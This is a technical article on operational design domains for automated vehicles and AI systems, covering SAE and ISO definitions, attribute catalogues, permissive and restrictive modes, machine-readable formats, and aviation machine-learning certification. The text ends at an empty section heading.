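# Operational design domains for AI systems: setting limits on conditions of use and managing risk on both sides of them

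## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions for which a maker has designed an automated system. The idea comes from automated driving and has spread to aviation, rail, finance and general-purpose AI, where it fits less well. For example, a car might have a feature that does all the driving on a motorway in dry weather and daylight. The maker has run it in those conditions for years and has a good record. Nobody has run it through a city in snow, where lane markings disappear, people step out between parked cars and the car needs far more distance to stop. It might cope there, but no evidence shows that it would, so the maker states an ODD of motorways in dry weather and daylight. In principle, any condition the car meets is either inside or outside the ODD's boundary.

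### The definition and where it came from

Most writers take their definition of an operational design domain (ODD) from J3016, a vocabulary for driving automation that the engineering body SAE International revises every few years. The current version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines an ODD as the "operating conditions under which" a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". The conditions can concern weather, place, time of day, or traffic and road features that must be present or absent. One of its examples is a truck that may drive only by day, within a particular sea port and on specific roads from there to a distribution centre 30 miles away. A feature has a single ODD, however many conditions it includes, and all of them must hold at once. For example, a feature designed for use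 on motorways, in dry weather and by day is outside its ODD on a dry motorway at midnight.

The first edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014) used the term "driving mode" rather than "ODD". A driving mode is a type of driving, such as merging onto an expressway or crawling through a traffic jam. It leaves out conditions such as darkness, snow and whether the car is still in the area it has maps for. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016) introduced the ODD to cover limits of geography, road, environment, traffic, speed and time, and kept driving modes as one component. By 2021 SAE was advising against using "driving mode" to describe an ODD, calling the term imprecise.

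American regulators took up the term in the same month as that 2016 edition. The federal policy announced in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. DOT Issues Federal Policy for Safe Testing and Deployment* (2016) came with a 15-point safety assessment. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists the ODD first among those points in its summary, *Accelerating the Next Revolution in Roadway Safety*. J3016 contained the present wording by June 2018, according to the glossary entry in *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) from BSI, the British standards body.

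J3016 is better known for its levels, which run from 0 to 5 and sort features by how they divide the driving between software and a person. At Levels 1 and 2, the software steers, controls speed, or does both while a human driver supervises. At Level 3, the software does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when asked. The motorway feature is Level 3. At Level 4, the software also carries out the fallback, the response to a failure or to leaving the ODD. Features at Levels 1 to 4 have limited ODDs, but SAE International expects only those at Levels 3 and 4 to monitor the limits themselves and prevent operation beyond them.

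Level 5 has no such limits, but it is only expected to handle conditions that a typically skilled human driver in the same region of the world could handle. A Level 5 car could still pull over in a white-out or a flood and wait for it to pass.

### Hazard, risk and what remains

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment*, guidance for carmakers from the University of York, gives two that apply to the motorway feature: low, bright sun, which may impair a camera, and water or ice on the road, which lengthens the stopping distance. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, and a limit can reduce either. The maker can rule out low sun so that the camera is less likely to miss a stationary car, and cap the speed so that the crash is less severe if the camera misses one anyway.

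Residual risk is the risk that remains after all such measures, and it is never zero for a system that learns from data. When a conventional program fails a test, an engineer can look for the faulty line and repair it, but a neural network has no such line. Wiesbrock (2026) argues in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that an AI system will always have some shortcomings for this reason.

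In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Makers must supply structured evidence that their system poses "no unreasonable risk", according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), which is a less strict standard than zero risk. Whether a risk is reasonable depends on where and in what conditions the vehicle drives, so the draft rules required makers to describe the ODD. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the description had to cover geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users.

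Excluding a condition from the operational design domain does not remove its risk. If the maker excludes darkness, the owner still has to get home at night and drives the car by hand. Hawkins starts from the point that a road vehicle has to be safe in all conditions, even if it can only be shown to drive itself safely in some.

### What people confuse it with

A system's **target operational domain** is the set of real conditions it may meet where it is deployed. BSI (2023), which takes the term from ISO 34503, the international standard for describing ODDs, notes that these may include conditions outside the ODD. If the maker sells the motorway feature to commuters in northern England, its target operational domain includes spray, roadworks, fog and December drives home after sunset. The maker writes the ODD but has little control over the target operational domain beyond choosing where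 to sell.

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines a system's **intended purpose** as the use for which the provider intends it, including the context and conditions of use. The provider specifies that use in its instructions and technical documentation, and also in advertising and sales statements. The Act leaves most requirements for cars to vehicle-approval law, so the motorway feature is only an illustration here. An ODD can form part of an intended purpose, but the two can easily differ. For example, an advertisement that shows the car driving smoothly through rain may widen the intended purpose in law without making the feature any better in rain. The same article defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from human behaviour, or interaction with other systems, that could reasonably be expected. A driver who falls asleep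 at the wheel on a dry motorway at noon is misusing the feature, even though every condition in its ODD still holds.

An ODD states which conditions a system is meant to handle, while a training distribution describes how often each condition appears in the training data. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who draws 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and a tester who reverses the numbers measures 86%. At the actual German ratio of about three dogs to four cats, the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers stayed inside the domain of cat and dog pictures, but neither measured the accuracy a German customer would experience. Similarly, a maker can write "daylight" into an ODD and train almost entirely on summer noons, which leaves the hour before sunset inside the ODD but nearly absent from the data. Conversely, including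 a few thousand hours of night footage in the training set does not bring night into the ODD.

**Capability** is what the feature can actually do. It may exceed the ODD, since SAE International recognises that makers may set limits for business reasons, such as revenue or risk management, as well as technical ones. It may also fall short. If the ODD includes ordinary daylight and the feature fails in it, the ODD stays the same and the maker's claim is wrong. SAE International defines the ODD as the conditions a system is designed for, whereas ISO's *Taxonomy for operational design domain* (2022), a draft of ISO 34503, describes it as the conditions in which the system can drive safely. The SAE wording is more useful because it allows for evidence that the maker is wrong. It also fits the systems engineering habit, described in *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), of separating what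 capabilities a system needs from how to build it. An ODD of "motorway, dry, daylight" creates needs, such as recognising a stationary lorry in time to brake, and testing shows whether the feature meets them.

A feature's level of automation describes how the work is divided between person and software, and its ODD describes the conditions in which that division applies. Driverless airport shuttles on fixed, physically enclosed courses have operated at Level 4 for decades. A Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build, despite the lower number. SAE International therefore asks that descriptions of a feature include both the level and the ODD, and calls the pair a usage specification. The maker assigns the level according to design intent, and no test can determine it.

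### What an ODD commits its maker to show

J3016 is a vocabulary and imposes no requirements, so a maker can write down an ODD without proving anything. According to Hawkins, the maker must then show that the vehicle drives itself safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then achieves a safe state. The vehicle can do this by handing control to a human driver or by reaching a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside.

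An example from SAE International shows how awkward it can be to detect when a car has left its ODD. A Level 3 highway feature has an ODD that requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature continues by using other sensors, a digital map and the car ahead until they reappear. Later the lines fade for longer, and the feature prompts the person to take over. On a literal reading of the ODD, the car left it both times, but SAE International does not treat every brief lapse as an exit, because the system determines when a change calls for the fallback. This is sensible engineering, since a car that handed back control at every worn patch of paint would be dangerous. However, it means that the boundary the software applies differs slightly from the written list of conditions.

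Suppose that on the same road, with clear lane markings and the sun high, the feature fails to recognise a lorry standing half across the lane. Every listed condition holds, so the car is still inside its operational design domain, and a fallback designed for leaving the domain does not start. The car hits the lorry even if the monitor and the handover procedure both work perfectly.

Suppose the ODD excludes roadworks, and a crew has laid temporary lines and left the old ones showing. The camera detects clear markings, and the software classes the roadworks as normal road. The feature drives well on ordinary motorway and would hand over properly if prompted, but the misclassification means that nothing triggers the handover.

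A handover can also fail when detection works perfectly. A feature may detect that the lane lines have vanished and immediately ask the person in the driver's seat to take over, but that person may be asleep. SAE International still counts the sleeper as the fallback-ready user, because it assigns roles according to the system's design, regardless of how the person behaves. Some Level 3 features can pull onto a clear shoulder unaided, but Level 3 does not guarantee that they can do so everywhere in their ODD.

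A long record of uneventful motorway driving is good evidence of how a system drives inside its operational design domain (ODD), but almost no evidence of whether it can detect the ODD's boundary or what happens beyond it. Some designers address this by starting with the safe state the vehicle must be able to reach and deriving the ODD from that. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) proposes limiting the ODD of a remotely driven vehicle to conditions in which the vehicle can reach a safe state without help from the remote operator or the radio link.

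### Why draw a boundary at all

The main argument for bounding use concerns testing. Nobody can check the claim that a car is safe everywhere, because a test programme is a sample and "everywhere" doesn't specify what to sample. An ODD specifies the conditions that tests need to cover. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a filter that cuts the possible test scenarios down to those relevant to the system's intended scope. The maker of the motorway feature can leave city snow out of the test plan and use the time to test merging lorries and debris. Hawkins adds that the ODD helps engineers to build simulations and to judge whether a data set covers enough of the relevant conditions. Where the evidence is too thin, at dusk for instance, the maker can also restrict the ODD further instead of scrapping the product.

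Even a narrow operational design domain, such as a dry motorway in daylight, contains more situations than anyone could write down, so testers have to treat them statistically. Defining the domain still gives the maker a claim specific enough for evidence to disprove.

A system can meet conditions outside its ODD while it is operating. Airport shuttles come close to an exception, because barriers and shelter keep traffic and weather off their course, but on a motorway it can start to rain at any time. Makers can foresee rain, but they may overlook other conditions. Hawkins warns that important conditions missing from an ODD may also be missing from the whole assurance process, and may come to light only as hazards that nobody anticipated. Published catalogues of conditions help, and they overlap a good deal, but none of them guarantees completeness.

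Smoke from a burning field might drift across a dry road at noon. Neither the ODD nor the test plan drawn from it includes smoke, and the monitor checks only for rain and darkness. Hawkins recommends reviewing the ODD throughout the system's life and adding conditions as the need appears. That should help the next car that meets smoke, but it is much less clear what protects the first one.

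## Writing the boundary as a list of conditions

A maker can use a published catalogue to check for conditions missing from an ODD, such as smoke. One such catalogue is *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), a specification for the British standards body BSI. It lists smoke and pollution with fog, dust and volcanic ash as things in the air that can obscure a sensor's view. Experts who write an ODD before the system exists typically work through such a catalogue one attribute at a time, deciding which values the system should handle. Once engineers have recordings of the system at work, they can also derive limits from them.

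### The attributes in ISO 34503

ISO (2023) published the international catalogue, ISO 34503, in August of that year. It builds on Khastgir's taxonomy, and BSI withdrew the British document in March 2025. Both documents divide the conditions into three groups. Scenery is everything with a fixed position, such as roads, junctions, tunnels and traffic lights. A lifting bridge counts as scenery because it stays in place as it opens and closes. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity, which includes satellite positioning and mobile signal. Dynamic elements are the traffic and the automated vehicle itself, including its speed.

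The table gives some sample attributes, with units and bands from Khastgir.

| Group | Attribute | Measure | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Lane width | metres | at least 3.7 m in one sample ODD |
| Scenery | Surface condition | category | icy, flooded, standing water, wet |
| Environmental conditions | Wind | m/s, as an average and as gusts | fresh breeze 8.0–10.7; gale 17.2–20.7 |
| Environmental conditions | Rain | mm/h | light below 2.5; moderate 2.5–7.6; heavy 7.6–50; violent 50–100; cloudburst above 100 |
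| Environmental conditions | Snowfall | visibility | light above 1 km; heavy below 0.5 km |
| Environmental conditions | Light | lux | day above 2,000; night below 1 |
| Dynamic elements | Traffic | density, volume, flow rate, type of road user | cyclists, animals, ambulances |

A limit can be ambiguous even when it has a unit. Rain can vary within seconds and over tens of metres, so Khastgir requires an ODD to state the period and area over which the maker averages it. Suppose two makers both write "up to 5 mm/h", but one means a one-minute reading from a gauge on the vehicle's roof and the other means a weather-radar reading for a square kilometre. In the same shower, the first vehicle may be outside its ODD while the second is still inside. Visibility measures how far a person can see, so it applies directly only to sensors that work at the wavelengths of the human eye. A visibility limit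 of 200 metres is therefore useful to a camera engineer but of little use to a radar engineer.

The catalogue is a tree in which rainfall is a branch of weather and light rain is a branch of rainfall. Under ISO's 2022 draft, a maker who includes a parent attribute also includes everything beneath it, so a maker who writes "rain" has committed to handling even a cloudburst. If the car can only handle rain below 2.5 mm/h, the maker has to write "light rain".

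Under ISO 34503, a statement can include a condition, exclude it or make it depend on another condition, and the limits should be objective. The draft lets makers add a time element, such as "up to 2 minutes of heavy rainfall". The maker of the motorway feature could use this to define in the ODD how a worn patch of paint differs from a vanished lane line, instead of leaving that to the software. The standard does not cover how to test each attribute or monitor it on the road.

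### Conditions that nobody listed

If an ODD mentions rain and darkness but not smoke, whether it covers smoke depends on whether the maker wrote it in permissive or restrictive mode. A permissive ODD covers everything the maker has not excluded, while a restrictive ODD covers only what the maker has included. ASAM, an association that writes standards for automotive development tools, gives the example of a blank ODD, which allows every attribute in the catalogue in permissive mode and none in restrictive mode.

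Makers will forget some conditions in either mode, but the consequences differ. If smoke is missing from a restrictive ODD, a car that recognises smoke hands over or stops, even if it could have driven on safely. This delays the passengers, and frequent needless handovers may themselves be hazardous. If smoke is missing from a permissive ODD, the car may drive on through it, although nobody has tested the car in smoke.

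The catalogue can also grow after the maker has finished the ODD. In ASAM's example, a catalogue divides rainfall into low, medium, heavy and thunderstorm, and somebody later adds "cloud burst". A permissive ODD then includes cloudbursts automatically, without anyone editing the ODD or testing the car. A restrictive ODD that allows only low and medium rain by name still excludes them. But if the maker had allowed "rainfall" as a whole, even a restrictive ODD would include cloudbursts, because the new entry would inherit permission from its parent category.

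ASAM recommends restrictive mode as the overall setting. It quotes Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021), which argues from SAE International's definition of an ODD that an unforeseen feature belongs outside it, because a system is unlikely to have been designed specifically for that feature. According to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), permissive mode is convenient for very wide ODDs, and makers can also choose the mode for each attribute. For example, an ODD could allow every kind of road sign but only two named road surfaces.

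*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) uses restrictive mode for a reusable ODD template. The template has no default for which side of the road traffic drives on, so a maker cannot complete an ODD without choosing one. It does have a default lane width of 2.7 metres, so a maker who forgets about lane width gets a limit that nobody chose for that vehicle.

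Restrictive mode determines how to interpret the ODD document, but it doesn't enable a car to detect smoke. If the runtime monitor checks only for rain and darkness, the car will drive into smoke in either mode. The mode matters in a later investigation, because with a restrictive ODD the maker cannot argue that the car was operating as designed.

### Conditions that interact

A taxonomy is a tree of attributes with a range of values for each. An ontology adds the relations between the attributes, such as that rain wets the road and a wet road lengthens the braking distance. Writers on ODDs often use the two words interchangeably, but the difference matters when conditions interact.

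ISO's draft gives the example of a system that may drive at up to 70 km/h without rain and up to 40 km/h with it. A maker who can only write a separate range for each attribute has no way to express this. Let *v* be the speed in km/h and *r* the rainfall in mm/h, and suppose the system can handle rain of up to 7.6 mm/h. The separate ranges 0 ≤ *v* ≤ 70 and 0 ≤ *r* ≤ 7.6 form a rectangle, and one corner of it is driving at 70 km/h in moderate rain. The maker could cap the speed at 40 km/h in all weather, but this wastes much of what the system can do on a dry road. The domain the maker wants is L-shaped:

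*v* ≤ 70 if *r* = 0, and *v* ≤ 40 if 0 < *r* ≤ 7.6.

The corner matters because braking distance depends on both speed and friction. It is roughly *v*²/(2*μg*), where *v* is now in metres per second, *μ* is the friction between tyre and road, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If *μ* is 0.7 on a dry road and 0.4 on a wet one, a car braking from 70 km/h needs about 28 metres to stop on the dry road and 48 metres on the wet one. If it starts to brake 40 metres from an obstacle, it stops in time on the dry road but hits the obstacle on the wet one, even though speed and rainfall are both within their ranges. From 40 km/h on the wet road, it needs only about 16 metres.

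Khastgir points out that checklists may be unable to express limits on combinations of conditions. A table with one row per attribute can allow motorways and allow rain, but it may have nowhere to put "no motorways in rain", which a written ODD can add as an exception. Other conditional limits include ASAM's top speed that falls from 80 to 40 km/h in heavy fog, and a rule from Skoglund and colleagues that lanes must be wider than 2.6 metres if the ODD includes trucks. An expert has to suspect an interaction before writing a rule for it, and a list of 50 attributes contains 1,225 pairs that could interact.

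### A format that software can read

In April 2025, ASAM (2025) released the first full version of OpenODD, a standard for writing ODDs that computers can process. A maker can write the ODD as a spreadsheet or in YAML, a readable plain-text format, and convert between the two. ASAM's earlier concept paper compares an ODD to a database query. Every possible situation either meets the conditions or does not, and the ODD is the set of situations that do.

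This lets software quickly sort test scenarios into those inside and outside an ODD, find the ones that a new version adds or removes, or compare a vehicle's ODD with a description of the city where someone wants to use it. In ASAM's example, the city has cyclists, dense traffic, fog and snow. The vehicle's ODD includes none of these, so the vehicle may not drive itself there.

Traffic in the same city moves at up to 60 km/h, while the vehicle's ODD has a maximum of 50. The 50 km/h limit is the vehicle's own top speed, so it can still share the street if it can cope with faster traffic. Software that simply compared the two numbers would flag another mismatch, so the ontology has to define the vehicle's speed and the speed of surrounding traffic separately.

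*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) describes a tool that translates YAML into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that checks whether any set of values can make all the formulas true at once. The tool was tried on a parking assistant's ODD, which requires a curved parking area more than 12 metres long. The ODD excludes areas that have puddles or snow and also lie on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. For a curved, snow-covered area 13 metres long on the shoulder, the solver finds no solution, so the situation is outside the ODD. Running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations, up to 5,000, even for an ODD with 1,000 variables.

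The solver can also check an ODD for contradictions before anyone uses it. If one line requires a dry road and another requires standing water, no situation satisfies both. But an ODD passes if even one situation satisfies it, so the check misses a contradiction that affects only night driving as long as some daytime situation satisfies the ODD.

Missing measurements are more dangerous. Suppose the sensor that reads the parking surface fails, so the description of the snowy shoulder has no entry for the surface. The solver can fill the gap with any value, including a clean surface, so it reports that the situation fits the ODD. A maker can catch this by also checking whether the situation could be outside the ODD. If both are possible, the measurements aren't enough to decide, and the cautious choice is to treat the vehicle as outside.

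A solver cannot check whether a limit is the one its author meant. For example, ASAM's concept paper tries out two notations and defines "too cold" as below 20 °C in one and below −20 °C in the other, and a computer would accept either limit.

### A worked example

Suppose a town wants a driverless shuttle between its railway station and its hospital. The maker might write the following ODD:

1. Anything not listed here is outside.
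2. Place: the mapped 3 km route between the station and the hospital.
3. Surface: asphalt, dry or wet, without standing water, snow or ice.
4. Light: at least 2,000 lux.
5. Rain: up to 7.6 mm/h, averaged over one minute at the shuttle's own gauge.
6. Wind: up to 10 m/s averaged over two minutes, with gusts up to 15 m/s.
7. Visibility: at least 200 metres.
8. Other road users: cars, vans, buses, cyclists and pedestrians.
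9. Speed: up to 25 km/h.
10. If rain is falling or the road is wet, speed up to 15 km/h.

On a grey afternoon, the shuttle follows a cyclist along the route at 12 km/h. The light is 3,000 lux, the rain is 2 mm/h, the wind is gentle and visibility is 2 km. The asphalt is wet but has no standing water. Every condition on the list is met, so the shuttle is inside its ODD.

An hour later the rain has stopped, but the road is still wet and the shuttle is travelling at 20 km/h. Line 3 allows a wet road and line 9 allows 20 km/h, but line 10 does not allow them together, so the shuttle is outside its operational design domain. It can get back inside by slowing to 15 km/h. A limit tied only to falling rain, like the one in ISO's example, would have let the shuttle speed up while the road was still wet.

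Further on, a blocked drain has left a film of water a few millimetres deep across the lane, and the shuttle approaches it at 10 km/h. The text does not make clear whether this is inside the boundary. Line 3 allows a wet road and forbids standing water, but does not give the depth that separates them. Line 1 does not help, because the list mentions both conditions. The maker could write "no water deeper than 5 mm", but the shuttle would then need a way to measure a puddle's depth before driving into it.

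The ODD for an automated vehicle trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park had the same gap. Khastgir reproduces it both as a checklist and as written text. The checklist allows snow and standing water in "small depths only", without giving a number, and the written text omits the depth limit. The checklist forbids ice, while the text only leaves it out of the surfaces it allows. Both versions therefore exclude ice in restrictive mode, but in permissive mode the written one would let the vehicle drive on it. Neither version sets a top speed, and the wind limit of 15 m/s could refer to the average or to gusts.

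### Railways, welds and mines

The German specification DIN DKE SPEC 99004, published in 2025, applies the idea to railways. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train maker Alstom report in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it defines an ODD as the operational domain for which an AI system or one of its features is specifically designed. The wording is close to SAE International's, but "AI system" replaces "driving automation system", so the definition also covers software that doesn't drive trains.

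One example is a model that looks for defects in photographs of welds. Experts set limits on the image's brightness, its rotation (30 degrees either way) and the shift of the part within the image (5 mm). These attributes describe the picture rather than the factory, so they should be much easier to monitor than fog or standing water. Software can check every image before passing it to the model. But a photograph can meet all three limits and still show a kind of weld that was missing from the training data. The experts would need another attribute, such as the type of joint or metal, to exclude it.

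A list that works in one field may not suit another. Castellanos-Ardila, Punnekkat and colleagues found the road-vehicle specification inadequate for mines as it stood, and wrote a mining version in *A Context-Specific Operational Design Domain for Underground Mining (ODD-UM)*. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues want all AI applications to have ODDs. This seems realistic where experts can name the attributes that matter, as they can for photographs of welds, but it is much harder for a general-purpose model that accepts whatever people type.

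### Whether the list can ever be complete

The standards bodies accept that no ODD will cover everything in the target operational domain. ASAM separates the completeness of the ODD from the completeness of the catalogue of attributes it draws on. A maker can place every attribute in the catalogue inside or outside the boundary, and software can check that none is missing, but the catalogue itself will always leave something out.

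Defenders of such lists can reply that the lists need to include only the attributes that change the risk. Skoglund and colleagues take a similar view of testing, where makers often leave out increasingly improbable situations if the chance that these pose an unreasonable risk is low enough. This standard is sensible, since including every shop sign along the shuttle's route would make the list too long to read without making the shuttle safer.

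In *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving*, Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024) found ISO 34503 too detailed for comparing systems and reduced it to six categories: country, road users, road types, environmental conditions, speed, and an open category for anything else. They kept the attributes that depend most on the use case or have the most influence on what the technology can do, and dropped wind and temperature. The shorter list is good enough for comparing two robotaxis, but it would be a poor basis for running the hospital shuttle if the shuttle were tall and light enough for a gust to push it sideways.

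Which attributes change the risk therefore depends on the vehicle, its sensors and the other conditions at the time. The colour of a lorry, for example, matters when a camera fails to pick out a white one against a bright sky. The reply is right about what a list needs to contain, but it gives the maker no way to tell whether the list is complete. Experts can find some of the missing attributes by analysing hazards and studying past accidents, and trials will reveal others, mostly the common ones. A condition that occurs on average once in a million kilometres has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a trial of 100,000 kilometres.

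## Finding the boundary in data

Experts who write an ODD one attribute at a time start from what they know about roads, weather or welds. A learned component also needs a boundary defined in terms of data, because it gets its behaviour from examples and may fail in conditions they don't cover. The problem is especially clear in aviation, where engineers are used to accounting for every line of safety-critical software.

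In conventional avionics, an engineer can trace a requirement, such as a warning below a certain height, to the code that carries it out. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that this fails for a neural network because its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can match a requirement to particular weights. Testers of ordinary software also measure how much of the code their tests run, but this measure fails for a neural network because every input exercises all of its neurons to some degree, so a single test can score 100%.

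Engineers who can't trace an output to a requirement can still check whether the system was operating in conditions it was designed for. A blog summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats the declared domain as a "proxy" for traceability in this way. This works only if someone can tell from the input data whether the system is inside that domain.

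### From the aircraft down to the model

Aviation engineers start with an operational domain for the whole aircraft. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, define this as a specification of all the foreseeable conditions in which the product should fulfil its missions. The specification is a set of written requirements, whereas a target operational domain consists of the real conditions.

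The engineers then allocate the operational domain down through the layers of the design, as they do with other requirements. Each layer's ODD is the set of conditions in which that layer has to work. The lowest two layers are the machine-learning constituent and the model inside it. The constituent contains one or more models, along with the hardware and software that prepare their inputs and process their outputs.

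The attributes fall into three groups: the environment, such as air temperature or blur in a camera image; operation, such as altitude and pitch; and system health. System health covers whether a layer has to keep working with a failed sensor or a damaged control surface. An aircraft can therefore leave an ODD because a sensor fails, even if the weather and its flight path stay the same.

Kaakai and colleagues illustrate the allocation with a flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft should function. They give speed as a Mach number, the ratio of true airspeed to the local speed of sound. Suppose a machine-learning subsystem helps only with take-off. Its constituent receives the part of the envelope from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The engineers have too little data on take-offs below sea level to train a model for them, so they restrict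 the model itself to 0 feet and above.

Even with the model's ODD restricted, the constituent still has to deal with take-offs between −1,300 and 0 feet. Its ordinary software must recognise these altitudes and keep the inputs from reaching the model, and another component must then produce the answer, for example with a conventional calculation.

A smaller ODD requires the maker to collect evidence for fewer conditions. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), EASA's guidelines require applicants to demonstrate complete coverage of the constituent's ODD. A layer's ODD can be larger than the aircraft's operational domain. Engineers may design a model to work slightly beyond the conditions they expect, so that a small deviation from those conditions does not immediately take it outside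 its ODD.

### Rules and standards still in draft

EASA has published guidance on AI but is still writing the rules. Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and EASA describes the paper's objectives as usable but not definitive. On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03, which adds systems that operate with a person present only remotely or with nobody present. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August.

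EASA's formal rulemaking began with NPA 2025-07, a proposal published on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU AI Act. The proposal is generic, and Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply it to individual fields of aviation regulation. In a conference paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants what the boundaries of the intended operational domain are and what the system should not be used for.

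A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment standards, is writing an industry standard to go with these rules, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year. The committee's slides for an American regulators' meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. But the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027.

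In the meantime, regulators handle applications case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and will not accept them in components at the two highest levels of criticality. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began with a low-risk product from Collins Aerospace, a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins submitted a description of the network's ODD along with the training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy existing rules. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so this case is a much easier test of the approach than a model that flies the aircraft.

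### Six categories of data

Kaakai and colleagues developed six categories of data that a model may encounter for the planned standard. The examples below come from their take-off model, which is limited to Mach 0 to 0.4 and 0 to 15,000 feet.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one attribute at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
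| Corner case | Two or more attributes at their limits | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Outlier | Data outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft |
| Inlier | Data that an error has moved into the interior | 20,000 ft wrongly scaled to 2,000 ft, at Mach 0.35 |
| Novelty | Data that looks inside because the ODD lacks an attribute | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

Their formal definition of a corner case requires at least one attribute at its limit, which would make every edge case a corner case too. All their examples have two attributes at their limits, so the table follows the examples.

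A data point's category depends on which layer's ODD the engineer is using. A take-off at Mach 0.1 from sea level is an edge case for the model but nominal for the constituent, whose domain continues down to −1,300 feet. A point at Mach 0.4 and −1,300 feet is a corner case for the constituent and an outlier for the model. An engineer who tests only the model would reasonably leave that point out, although the constituent has to handle it.

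A table that gave only the two ranges would include some infeasible corners. Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, for example, would mean an aircraft standing on a runway at that altitude, and no such runway exists. Kaakai and colleagues therefore cut this corner off the take-off domain, which makes it a pentagon, and count the point as an outlier.

An outlier can also reveal a mistake in the ODD. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so a record at Mach 0.5 and 5,000 feet would be outside the written limits even though the flight was routine. Either the maker meant to leave cargo aircraft out, or someone missed a requirement. In the second case, the constituent's limit should rise to Mach 0.5, and the engineers have to check whether the model needs new training data for the added speeds.

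Inliers are harder to catch. If someone records 20,000 feet as 2,000 feet, the record looks like an ordinary take-off, and a range check will not flag it because 2,000 feet is within the range. A model that learns from it may produce a control setting suited to 20,000 feet when the aircraft is at 2,000 feet. During operation, an independent altitude reading could expose the error.

### Novelty and the missing attribute

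A second altitude reading cannot reveal a novelty, because every recorded value is correct. In Kaakai and colleagues' example, the ODD has only two attributes, altitude and Mach number, and the engineers collected the training data in cool air. An aircraft then takes off in warmer air at 14,000 feet, at an airspeed that would have been Mach 0.3 in the cool air. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number, 0.225 in this example. The model receives a normal input and responds as it would to an ordinary take-off at Mach 0.225.

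Their numbers exaggerate the effect. The speed of sound rises with the square root of absolute temperature, so a fall from Mach 0.3 to 0.225 would require air about 200 °C warmer than standard for that altitude. Air 30 °C warmer than standard would lower Mach 0.3 only to about 0.28. The smaller shift would probably do less harm, but it would also be harder to notice.

Collecting more data with the same two attributes can't solve this. Suppose the right response depends on altitude, Mach number and temperature, but the system records only the first two. Two take-offs that differ only in temperature then have identical records, so any monitor that uses those records must produce the same output for both, whatever its method. Smoke creates the same problem for a car that records only rain and light.

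Kaakai and colleagues conclude that monitoring during operation may miss novelties, because engineers who knew how to detect the relevant feature would already have included it in the ODD. A partial exception is a model output that is itself out of range, such as a control setting that the aircraft cannot physically reach. The system can reject that output without knowing what caused it, but it would accept a setting that is wrong but plausible.

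Most of the protection therefore has to come from finding the right attributes during design. Test results and service records can help if engineers look for cases that match on every attribute but needed different responses. A missing attribute is one likely explanation for such cases, although a faulty sensor could cause them too. Once engineers add temperature, they can identify the warm take-off and decide whether to exclude it or train the model for it.

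### Deriving a boundary from records

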